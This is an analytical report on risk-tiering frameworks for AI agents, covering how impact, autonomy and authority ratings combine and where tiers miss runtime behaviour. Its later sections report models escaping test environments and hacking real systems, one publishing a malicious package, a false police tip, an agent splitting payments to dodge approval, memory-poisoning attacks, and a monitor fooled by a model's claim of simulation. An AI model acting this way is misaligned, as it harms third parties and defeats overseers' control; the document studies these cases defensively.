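Two baselines from July 2026 rate authority alongside impact and autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, "action authority", reversibility and "blast radius" (the scale of potential harm). An agent is placed in the top tier if it scores 3 on any dimension or reaches the highest autonomy level on the scale by Feng and colleagues.

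Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, wrote a formula for banks:

score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. The tool score adds 0.5 for each tool that reads internal data and up to 5 for each that makes irreversible changes, with a maximum of 20. An overall score of at least 28.5 puts an agent in Tier 1, the strictest, and one of at least 15.2 puts it in Tier 2.

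| Model | What people rate | Who rates it | When | What the result decides | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | The agent's authority and autonomy | The organisation using it | During purchase or development, and before a change of scope | Security controls in six areas | Mainly fixed software controls outside the agent |
| Huang | Data access and autonomy | The organisation, with security leaders approving each increase | Before launch, with quarterly security assessments | One of nine sets of controls | Access limits, approvals and monitoring |
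| Safin and Balta | Reach, reversibility and the user's role | The system's designers | During design | Whether the design is workable, and how to adjust it | Tool restrictions and checkpoints |
| Arora and colleagues | Each action | The development team | Before development, with new tests after model upgrades | Whether the agent may act, propose or do neither | Prompts, tool definitions, rule-checking software and monitors |
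| Sebastian and colleagues | The decision's ambiguity and risk | Business leaders | For each use of AI | How people and AI share the decision | Set limits, monitoring and a named owner |
| Liu and colleagues | Twelve dimensions and an autonomy level | Governance staff, risk officers or developers | At intake, and after changes to the agent or its setting | A tier and recommended controls | Left to the organisation |
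| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Impact, autonomy and tools | The business owner rates impact, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns | At registration | A tier and the tests to pass | Software that blocks agents without a valid test result |

A rating of authority concerns particular tools, data or actions, so engineers can turn it fairly directly into permissions. A tier is more useful for deciding how thoroughly to test an agent and who should approve it. For example, Narayanan and Nagaraj require tests against malicious prompts in Tier 1 but only checks on the agent's outputs in Tier 3.

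### Two cases where the ratings disagree

Suppose an ambulance service uses an agent to rank emergency calls. The agent reads transcripts and caller locations, then shows dispatchers a ranked list. It can't send an ambulance or change a record, but dispatchers normally work down the list without checking it. Even with this little authority, the agent could cause a death by ranking a heart attack thirtieth.

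Suppose a software company gives an agent full control of a test system, so it can delete anything there. The system contains no real data, is not connected to other systems, and is replaced with a fresh copy every morning. The agent has wide authority inside the system but can do little harm.

| Model | Emergency call ranking | Disposable test system |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Scope 1, going by its authority | Scope 3 or 4 |
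| Huang | 3 out of 9 | 9 out of 9 |
| Safin and Balta | Read-only and highly autonomous, usually a workable combination | Level 2 agency, safe local tools |
| Arora and colleagues | Probably autonomous, as a read-only task | Autonomous |
| Sebastian and colleagues | Consequential or strategic | Routine |
| Liu and colleagues | Top tier | Top tier |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Tier 2, narrowly | Tier 3 |

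AWS's and Huang's ratings put the two agents in the wrong order. Huang's controls for read-only agents would help protect callers' medical details, but wouldn't reveal that the agent ranks heart attacks too low. For the test system, he would want a comprehensive security programme with AI-powered oversight, which seems excessive for a system the company discards every night.

Safin and Balta judge the test system correctly because they consider what an agent can reach and whether someone can undo its actions. They are less reliable on the emergency calls because they regard autonomous read-only agents as fairly safe, since such agents can't alter official records. But a bad ranking can still delay an ambulance if a dispatcher trusts the list. Under their approach, only the law would bring the problem to light. The EU's AI Act lists systems that prioritise emergency calls as high-risk, so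 the designers would have to provide human oversight. Arora and colleagues also allow a team to make the ranking advisory, but the team would have to recognise the danger itself.

Sebastian and colleagues handle both cases well because they start with the consequences of a wrong decision. Liu and colleagues also put the emergency agent in the top tier, because it affects the public. But they put the test agent there too, because it works without supervision, and the refund agent if the rater counts its payments as "full transaction execution authority". The tier would therefore be little help in deciding which agent needs attention first in a service that has all three.

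The result from Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula depends on how the rater reads the impact scale. Their benchmark for recommendations to a person who makes consequential decisions is an impact rating of 5. With that rating, full autonomy and two tools that read internal data, the emergency agent scores 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 1 = 15.4, barely enough for Tier 2. If the rater considered the possible deaths and chose 10, the agent would score 30.4 and enter Tier 1. They designed the scale for financial and operational harm at banks, and its highest benchmark is direct control over trading or credit decisions.

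The low rating for the test system also depends on its isolation. If someone loads real customer records into it, or leaves a password there that works on the live system, the agent can do serious harm. A rater should check what the agent can reach rather than rely on the label "test".

### Whether a third rating helps

An impact rating would fix the most obvious problem with AWS's and Huang's models, but only if low authority can't cancel it out. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) multiplies four ratings: how critical the system is, its autonomy, its access permissions and how far its effects spread. If each rating ran from 1 to 3, the emergency agent might score 3 × 3 × 1 × 3 = 27 and the test agent 1 × 3 × 3 × 1 = 9. The emergency agent correctly scores higher, but its limited permissions still cut its score to a third of the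 maximum, even though they do nothing to protect a caller from a bad ranking.

Adding authority to a baseline of impact and autonomy creates a different problem, double counting. Narayanan and Nagaraj's benchmarks for impact run from read-only retrieval at 1 to direct write access at 10, so write access raises both the impact rating and the tool score. They capped the tool score so that a long list of harmless tools can't by itself lift an agent out of the lowest tier. The score still matters near tier boundaries, and seven of the 17 agents in their sample inventory would be in a lower tier if their tool scores were zero.

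Reviewing authority separately is most useful for finding permissions that an agent doesn't need. Suppose the refund agent's account can also delete customer records, which refunds don't require. A rater who considers only the agent's intended task would leave its impact and autonomy ratings unchanged, but a malicious message could now trick it into deleting the shop's customer list. A higher tier might bring more testing and monitoring but leave that permission in place. Whatever the agent's tier, the shop would do better to list everything the account can do and remove its permission to delete records.

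## How two ratings become one tier

Two organisations can agree on how much harm a system could do and how autonomously it acts, yet put it in different tiers because one multiplies the two ratings and the other uses the higher one. Some combination rules also rely on arithmetic that isn't valid for the ratings, and some allow a control to lower a system's tier even though the control is required because of that tier.

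### Four rules and three systems

Most schemes use one of four combination rules:

- Lookup table: someone decides in advance which tier goes with each pair of ratings, as in the US military's table for software.
- Highest rating: the larger rating sets the tier, as in NIST's high water mark.
- Sum or average: the assessor adds the ratings, and may divide by how many there are.
- Product: the assessor multiplies them.

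Suppose a hospital rates three systems from 1 to 5 for impact and for autonomy. A dose adviser suggests drug doses, but a doctor decides every case, so it gets 5 for impact and 1 for autonomy. A supply agent orders stock, and an employee reviews the orders each evening, so it gets 3 for both. A newsletter agent writes and sends a newsletter that nobody checks, so it gets 2 for impact and 5 for autonomy.

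The hospital's managers think that a system that can do little harm never needs strict controls, and that one that could kill someone always does. They write this lookup table, in which Tier 3 is the strictest:

| Impact | Autonomy 1–2 | Autonomy 3 | Autonomy 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| 3 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
| 4 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 3 |
| 5 | Tier 3 | Tier 3 | Tier 3 |

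The four rules then give these results:

| System | Lookup table | Highest rating | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose adviser | Tier 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Supply agent | Tier 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Newsletter agent | Tier 1 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

The dose adviser ranks first when the table is used but last when the two ratings are multiplied. Using the higher of the two ratings ties it with the newsletter agent, and its score would still be 5 if it controlled the drip without a doctor. Adding the ratings lets a low one offset a high one point for point. Multiplying them ranks two middling ratings above an extreme one paired with a low one, because 3 × 3 is more than 5 × 1.

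The table is the only rule that lets the managers decide each combination on its merits, but it becomes impractical with many ratings. A table for twelve ratings, each from 1 to 3, would need 531,441 cells.

According to Delegation Risk Framework's *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics*, the Cloud Security Alliance multiplies four ratings, each from 1 to 4 (worst), and treats a result of 7 to 24 as medium risk. A system rated 4 for criticality and spread but 1 for autonomy and permissions scores 4 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 16. A system rated 2 on everything also scores 16. Both are medium-risk, although a failure of the first could do far more damage.

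### When the numbers are only labels

Sums and products also depend on which numbers are assigned to the ratings. Ratings such as "low" and "high" form an ordinal scale, which gives an order but no distances, as Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*. Adding and multiplying need more than an order. Ten kilograms is twice as heavy as five, but an impact of 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as an impact of 2.

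Krisper lists several common ways to number five levels. If the hospital numbered its levels from 0 to 4, the dose adviser's product would be 4 × 0 = 0, so a system that could kill a patient would count as no risk. If each number were double the one before (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), the dose adviser would tie with the supply agent at 16. Renumbering wouldn't affect the lookup table, because its numbers only label rows and columns.

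The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which concerns proton therapy, raises the same objection to a method that multiplies three ratings. It adds that averaging several assessors' ratings isn't justified either. If one assessor rates an agent's impact 2 and another rates it 4, they would do better to find out why they disagree than to record a 3.

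Adding the two ratings can be legitimate if each level on both scales represents the same multiple of the level below. Suppose each impact level meant ten times the harm of the level below, and each autonomy level let through ten times as many errors. The sum would then rank systems by expected loss, because the levels would act as exponents of ten, and adding exponents multiplies the quantities they represent. Impact levels can work this way when they use money thresholds. But autonomy levels usually describe who approves what, which doesn't imply a fixed multiple of errors.

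A lookup table can also encode a sum. Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, engineers rate severity, exposure to the hazard and how well people can control the situation. The standard presents the results as tables, but Krisper shows that they follow from adding the three ratings. A total of 7 gives safety level A, and each further point raises the level, up to D at 10. Lowering a borderline rating by one point can therefore halve the development effort if it drops the level from D to C.

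More elaborate formulas don't add information. *CORTEX* (2025), a scoring scheme for AI vulnerabilities, transforms the product of likelihood and impact, then adds modifiers for context. In its example, a vulnerability with likelihood 1 scores 0.512 if its impact is 2 and 0.543 if its impact is 3, but ratings of 1, 2 and 3 can't support three decimal places. *AI Harmonics* (2025) avoids arbitrary numbers by using ranked categories of severity.

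### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

A risk matrix is a lookup table that assigns a priority to each combination of frequency and severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, compared these priorities with the quantity they are meant to represent, frequency × severity. A typical matrix might correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks can get the same priority, and a smaller risk can get a higher priority than a larger one.

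Krisper repeats an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an older edition of the US military standard, both arguably count as frequent, but an ounce is negligible and ten pounds is at least marginal, so the weekly leak gets the higher priority even though the other leak loses 52.5 pounds a week. An assessor could similarly underrate an AI agent that makes a trivial mistake every few minutes.

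The results can be even worse when frequency falls as severity rises. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain Cox's argument with a matrix that has only two levels on each axis. A hazard is low-risk if both ratings are low, high-risk if both are high, and medium-risk otherwise. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, "high" starts at 0.5, and frequency equals 0.75 minus severity:

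| Severity | Frequency | Category in the matrix | Frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.09 |

The hazard rated low is the largest risk of the three. With these numbers, any hazard in the low category is a bigger risk than any in the medium category, so a manager who followed the matrix would do worse than one who chose at random.

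Something similar could happen with impact and autonomy, because a sensible organisation gives less autonomy to systems that could do more harm. Its ratings would then tend to fall along a line like this one.

Cox also worked out what a matrix would need to look like to avoid the worst errors, which the blog post Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out. Every hazard in the top category must be a bigger risk than every hazard in the bottom one. A small change must not move a hazard straight from bottom to top. Equal risks should also share a category, at least at the extremes. With three levels on each axis and three categories, only one layout meets these conditions:

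| Frequency | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Medium | High |
| Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Low | Low | Low | Low |

According to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, most papers in one review of risk matrices coloured cells inconsistently, and some red cells represented smaller risks than yellow ones.

Taking the higher of the two ratings also breaks Cox's conditions, because it puts a system with high impact and low autonomy in the top tier. That may still be safer for AI systems. Cox's layout assumes that the lowest frequency category includes hazards that almost never happen. But the lowest autonomy level only means that a person has the job of stopping errors, and reviewers often miss them.

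### What defenders of matrices say

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's argument on twelve infections that people can catch from blood transfusions. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), the condition Cox warned about. The infections rated medium still carried more risk than those rated low, although risks within the low category varied a thousandfold. The researchers found an inversion only after adding four data points generated from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these points were rated medium although their calculated risks were well below that of a virus rated low. The researchers concluded that organisations should keep using matrices, but only to inform decisions.

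Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, argues that matrices promote discussion, which can be more useful than the rating itself. Talbot accepts most of the critics' findings but objects that they judge poorly defined matrices without considering the information people put into them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes matrices as useful for showing senior managers the main risks without too much detail.

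These arguments support using a matrix in a meeting more than using one to select a control baseline. People in a meeting can object to a rating that looks wrong, whereas a baseline turns the tier directly into required controls. Cox noted in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a way to test this for public warnings, by basing the matrix on probabilistic forecasts and evaluating the warnings consistently. An organisation could similarly check whether its higher-tier agents cause more incidents under the same controls.

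### TrustX ARC: twelve scores and an average that never matters

ARC, the TrustX framework by Liu and colleagues, turns its twelve scores of 1 to 3 and its autonomy level into a tier by using both the highest score and an average:

| Tier | When it applies | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Low | Every score is 1 and the average is below 1.5 | Documentation, basic human oversight, audit logs |
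| 2. Medium | The highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5 | Limits on behaviour, a kill switch, enhanced monitoring |
| 3. High | Any score is 3, or the autonomy level is L5 | Outside validation, continuous monitoring, regulatory reporting |

Levels L3 and L4 can also lift an agent from Tier 1 to Tier 2 in "borderline" cases, which Liu and colleagues don't define.

They say the average helps to separate low risk from medium, but it can't change an agent's tier. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2 or 3, and that score already puts the agent in Tier 2 or Tier 3.

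If we ignore the autonomy level, only one of the 531,441 possible sets of scores gives Tier 1, while 4,095 give Tier 2 and the other 99% give Tier 3. Real agents aren't spread evenly over these sets, but the paper's seven examples of typical agents are also all above Tier 1, with four in Tier 3 and three in Tier 2. A tool that only suggests code as a programmer types is in Tier 2, because it remembers the session and may see internal code. But elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues expect such a tool to be in Tier 1.

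Autonomy counts twice, as a dimension and as a level, and the two ratings can differ. An agent that acts while a person watches and can intervene scores 2 (medium) on the autonomy dimension. If the person can only watch and switch the agent off, it is also L5, which puts it in Tier 3.

The refund agent's power to pay is enough to put it in Tier 3. But Liu and colleagues score their example transaction agent 1 for action authority, the score for an agent that only reads or advises, although they describe such agents as executing payments. Their example averages 1.25 and ends up in Tier 2. The refund agent could therefore end up in either tier, depending on whether the assessor followed the definitions or copied the example.

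Liu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that ARC is too strict, and argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. Their examples support this. Ranking by average score would put physical agents such as surgical robots (1.92) below agents that call outside software (2.08). But the paper reports no test of whether ARC's tiers predict incidents.

### A control that lowers its own tier

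A rating that takes account of human review can become circular if the tier also requires human review. In the shop's own baseline, the higher of the refund agent's ratings for impact (2) and autonomy (3) put it in Tier 3. Suppose the shop adds human approval to the Tier 3 controls:

1. Nobody reviews the small refunds, so the agent is in Tier 3.
2. Tier 3 requires an employee to approve every refund.
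3. With approval in place, autonomy falls to 1 and the agent moves to Tier 2.
4. Tier 2 doesn't require approval, so the shop may drop it, and the agent returns to Tier 3.

The shop would probably stop at the third step. It would keep the approval and drop the daily cap and the automatic stop, which only Tier 3 requires. If the employee then approved refunds without reading them, the shop would no longer have the two controls that work without anyone's attention.

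The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) presents this sensitivity to controls as an advantage, because small improvements to autonomy guardrails can sharply reduce the risk score, which is the product of four ratings. An agent rated 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 scores 72, which is high-risk. If approvals cut its autonomy from 4 to 1, it scores 18 and becomes medium-risk. Canada's mitigation deduction has a similar but smaller effect. Oversight is less of a problem for ARC, because it lists basic human oversight among the controls for its lowest tier.

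Krisper criticises an older engineering method, failure mode and effects analysis, on similar grounds. Engineers using it multiply ratings, including one for how easily they can detect a failure, so better detection can greatly lower the score without reducing the hazard.

An organisation can avoid the circle by rating the system twice, before and after controls. People already use matrices to compare risk before and after a safety measure (Jensen, 2024, *Seven Attributes of Risk Assessment Matrixes*). *Risk matrices* (Pickering and Cowley, 2010) calls the risk left after a control the residual risk. The organisation should use the first rating to select the baseline and the second only to help decide whether the residual risk is acceptable.

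| Refund agent | Impact | Autonomy | Higher of the two | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before controls | 2 | 3 | 3 | The agent gets the Tier 3 baseline |
| After approval of every refund | 2 | 1 | 2 | Whether the shop accepts the residual risk |

The approval step now counts in the agent's favour without removing the daily cap.

Deciding what "before controls" means is harder. The software that enforces the $200 ceiling is itself a control. If the payment account would accept refunds of $10,000 without it, the worst day before controls would cost $4 million (400 × $10,000), and the impact rating would be 3. Almost any agent with access to money or records would look severe on this basis, and the top tier would fill up as it does under ARC.

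One compromise is to count fixed limits that the agent can't change, but not anything that relies on a person paying attention. The shop would then have to re-rate the agent whenever someone raised a limit.

### Counting the steps between checkpoints

Instead of choosing an autonomy level, an organisation can count how many steps an agent takes between human checkpoints. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own capacity, use this measure. If *h* is the chance of a harmful error at each step and *T* is the number of steps, then:

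chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − h)^T

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the chance grows like this:

| Steps between checkpoints | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 50 | 5% |
| 400 | 33% |
| 800 | 55% |

If each refund request is one step, 50 steps is an hour's work for the refund agent and 400 is a day's work. Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling the steps more than doubles the risk at low error rates, but their formula gives slightly less than double.

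Hourly checks give an employee a chance to find an error within an hour, before the agent repeats it or bases other decisions on it. They don't make the agent more accurate, so the probability of an error at some point in the day is still 33%. Approvals given without review shouldn't count as checkpoints.

The shop can also use the formula to decide how often to check. If it accepts a 5% chance of an error between checks, it can check about every 51 steps, or once an hour. With an error rate of 1% per step, it would have to check every five steps, or every six minutes. These results depend on what counts as a step. If each refund takes five tool calls and each call has a 0.1% chance of error, a day has 2,000 steps and an 86% chance of at least one error.

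### Adding reversibility and reach

The number of steps says nothing about how bad an error would be. Nagaraj and Lee add severity and reach in a formula adapted from the one banks use for loan losses:

expected harm ≈ chance of a harmful action × severity × reach

severity = size of the harm × (1 − chance of detecting it in time × chance of undoing it once detected)

Suppose the refund agent goes a full day between checkpoints, so the chance of a harmful action is 33%. If the agent misreads a rule, the mistake affects 20 customers and costs the shop $150 per customer. The shop has a 50% chance of noticing in time, and an 80% chance of recovering the money if it does. The expected harm is 0.33 × $150 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) × 20, or $594. Limiting the mistake to five customers would cut this to about $149. Multiplying is valid here because probabilities, dollars and numbers of customers are quantities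 rather than ranks.

Multiplying the averages can still understate the harm, because an attack can worsen every factor at once. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions of 12 steps each, with attacks affecting 3% of the sessions. An attack raised the chance of a harmful financial action at each step from 0.4% to 18%, reduced the share of harm that could be reversed from 85% to 25%, and multiplied the reach by 2.5. Multiplying the separate averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure was $1,775. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

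The model also supports removing dangerous permissions instead of adding reviews. In another example, each possible irreversible loss is at least $50,000, and the bank will tolerate an average loss of up to $2,500 in the worst 1% of sessions. Nagaraj and Lee prove that this average can't fall below about $29,700, however much the bank spends on detection and recovery, so the bank has to prevent the action itself. The proof assumes that review can't stop the irreversible action, and the result weakens if review sometimes can.

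The formula for steps also assumes that every step is equally risky and independent of the rest, but an agent that misreads a returns policy may misread it all day. Nagaraj and Lee say the three-factor formula is exact only if harms add up in a simple way. They chose all their numbers for illustration and say that estimating the real ones is an unsolved problem, partly because attackers adapt to defences.

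The shop could at least estimate its ordinary error rate by auditing refunds. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, it would have to check about 3,000 refunds, the number the agent handles in seven and a half days, and find no errors. Even then, the shop would learn little about an attack that nobody had tried yet.

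## What happens while an agent runs that a tier does not describe

An organisation assigns the tier before the agent starts work, whichever combination rule it uses. Any harm then comes from the specific actions the agent takes, the order it takes them in, and the tools and data it has at the time. Even a correct tier can leave out something important in at least five ways.

### One tier for every action

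The shop's baseline puts the refund agent in Tier 3 because nobody reviews the small refunds, but most of the agent's actions are much less risky than making a payment. For each request, it might look up an order, read the returns policy, track a parcel, make a payment and send an email. If Tier 3 required an employee to approve every action, that would mean 2,000 approvals a day, only 400 of them for payments.

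Several schemes avoid this by rating something smaller than the whole agent. The US military standard rates each safety-significant function, Arora and colleagues sort individual actions, and Singapore's IMDA wants checkpoints for certain kinds of action. But two actions of the same kind can carry different risks. An agent's email might harmlessly confirm a refund or promise money the shop doesn't owe, and nobody can tell which until the agent has written it.

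### Small actions that add up

A day of $200 refunds comes to $80,000, although each one is within the agent's authority. The agent could also get around its limit by splitting a customer's $600 claim into three payments of $200, each of which the software would accept.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) attributes this kind of harm to "the composition of authorized actions" rather than to any single action. The order of the actions can matter as much as their number. For example, an agent that reads one customer's record and then emails another customer may leak the first customer's address, even though it needs both permissions for its job.

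The shop's Tier 3 daily cap limits the total. IMDA also suggests requiring approval for unusual behaviour, which might catch three payments to one person within a minute. NIST's control for monitoring atypical account usage could help too, but it is not in the shop's moderate baseline.

### Tools and data that change after approval

Suppose the shop's payment tool takes amounts in cents. The agent sends "3000" to refund $30, and the tool rejects anything above 20,000 ($200). If the payment provider switches the tool to dollars, the same request pays $3,000 and the same limit allows $20,000, even though nobody has changed the agent, its instructions or its tier.

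IMDA tells organisations to decide in advance which changes need a review, and Liu and colleagues want an agent to be rated again when it or its setting changes. This works if someone at the organisation knows about the change, but Chu describes two cases where nobody might. A document that an agent finds on the web can put a false entry in the agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated task weeks later. A malicious supplier can hide instructions in the text that describes a tool to the agent.

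Chu cites one attack, MINJA, that planted false memories using only ordinary queries and succeeded 98.2% of the time. A customer might similarly tell the refund agent in March that the manager has waived the returns deadline. If the agent saves this as a note, it might pay an invalid claim in June, although no employee has done anything to prompt a new rating.

### Work passed to other agents

Suppose the shop adds a chatbot that answers questions and can't make payments, so it is in Tier 1. The chatbot can pass requests to the refund agent. If the refund agent accepts requests from the chatbot more readily than requests from customers, someone who misleads the chatbot might get a refund that would otherwise have been refused. This could happen even if each agent's tier is right for that agent on its own.

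Existing guidance covers much of this. For example, Hsu and colleagues advise testing the agents together, and IMDA advises giving each one its own identity. Agents that belong to someone else are harder to deal with. If a customer's shopping assistant negotiates with the refund agent, the shop can't rate or test the assistant.

### Actions nobody asked for

Suppose the payment tool stops working. The agent could wait, but it finds that its account can also issue gift cards and sends those instead. No employee told it to do this, and no customer tricked it. Its autonomy rating records that nobody reviews its small refunds, but not what it will do when it can't finish a task in the usual way.

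If an agent found a workaround, the off switch that NIST's AI framework calls for would help once someone noticed. The military standard ties safeguards to defined hazards, and engineers can't define a workaround that nobody has thought of.

### Agents that reached real systems in 2026

AI companies saw several such workarounds in 2026. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had left test environments and hacked real organisations. Many researchers at AI companies guessed that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened over the summer. By contrast, Anthropic searched about 481 million of its own transcripts and found four serious incidents.

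All four happened in hacking exercises that the same outside partner had built. The models had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional target, and ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. The models gained unauthorised access to real systems, and one of them, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed.

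In another exercise, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, as it normally did in such tests at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less severe cases. Claude models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. The models did these things during ordinary tasks such as web searches and data collection, according to a Korean summary on a developer forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026).

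While inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a police department's online form to send a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system flagged the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

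### Whether a correct tier would have helped

| Case | Internet access | Would a correct tier have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's four hacking exercises | On by mistake | Only if its controls included checking the isolation or monitoring the runs live |
| AISI's hacking exercise | On deliberately | Probably, if the tier prohibited open internet access |
| The police tip | On for the task | Probably not, because the task looked harmless |

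The partner's exercises belong in the top tier of almost any scheme, because the models could do severe harm and worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time. But the exercises were run in the mistaken belief that they were isolated, and a rater who shared that belief might have called them low-impact, like the disposable test system in the previous examples.

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The main failures were therefore in configuration and monitoring.

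A tier could still have helped by requiring better monitoring. Anthropic had strengthened the monitoring of its internal agents earlier in the year, but this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties. If a top-tier rating had required live monitoring of evaluations too, someone might have stopped the runs. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, but that a monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. A monitor with the same weakness might satisfy a baseline that requires only "continuous monitoring".

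The ratings also don't distinguish between models that behave differently in the same job. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions about 30% of the time. An organisation could replace one of these models with another without changing the system's impact, autonomy or authority.

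The police tip case lacked a rule about forms and a monitor that would have caught the submission sooner. IMDA's advice to require approval before an agent sends messages would cover a tip form if the software can tell the form from a search box. Anthropic responded by turning off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

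Anthropic now asks partners to state in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed. It also wants them to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the test and leaves the model with internet access, which would make the other sentence false.

Even a correctly configured environment can fail to contain a model. According to Anthropic's August post, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. OpenAI could have met an isolation requirement and still had the incident.

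### What US agencies count as an incident

In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the NSA (intelligence) and CISA (cybersecurity), published ten voluntary practices for such events in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they may also apply to organisations that use such agents.

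The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures for defining the task or ensuring human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. An incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but didn't.

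Applied to the refund agent, the definition might work like this:

| Event | SI control incident? |
|---|---|
| The agent misreads the returns policy and pays 400 wrong refunds of $200 | Probably not, because it stays within its task and limits |
| It splits a $600 refund into three payments to avoid approval | Yes, if the shop considers this significant |
| It tries to split the refund, but the software stops it | Probably a near-miss |
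| Hidden text in a complaint makes it pay $200 | No, because an attacker directed it |

A $600 payment might therefore count even if an $80,000 loss does not. The definition suits a laboratory that wants to know whether its agents evade control, but the shop would also need to track costly mistakes and attacks, which the definition leaves out.

The practices cover five stages:

- Prepare: put technical controls in place and get staff ready to respond.
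- Detect: monitor for unexpected activity, and test and protect the monitors.
- Respond: keep evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
- Recover: check and strengthen containment before restarting the agent.
- Report: tell affected parties, the government and the public.

Some of the technical controls address the mismatches directly. The agencies advise organisations to restrict communication between agents to intended channels, send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, and expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. They also caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, according to Johnson. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, had told Congress that AI companies rely almost entirely on such monitoring because there is too much data for people to read.

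The guidance has no tiers for systems. The agencies tell organisations to set their own criteria for scoring incident severity, and list severity scores as an area for future work. So the shop would have to write its own scale and use it to rate an incident after it happened.

### What the gap analyses counted

Researchers have also looked for gaps in the frameworks, but have only sometimes counted them. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) compared their company's list of AI risks with 18 laws, standards and other frameworks. Five frameworks closely match at least one risk in the list's agentic AI category, which includes tool use and problems between agents. Two, the EU's AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, have only weaker matches, and the other 11 have none. In the bias and fairness category, 12 frameworks have a close match.

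More frameworks closely match agentic AI than environmental impact, which has only four close matches. Which frameworks address agents matters more than how many do. Of the seven that Galdon Clavell and colleagues class as binding rules or auditable standards, only AIUC-1, a certification scheme written for agents, closely matches agentic AI. Their table also lists a close match for AIR 2024, a catalogue of risks drawn from regulations and company policies, although they write that all the frameworks with direct coverage date from 2025 or later.

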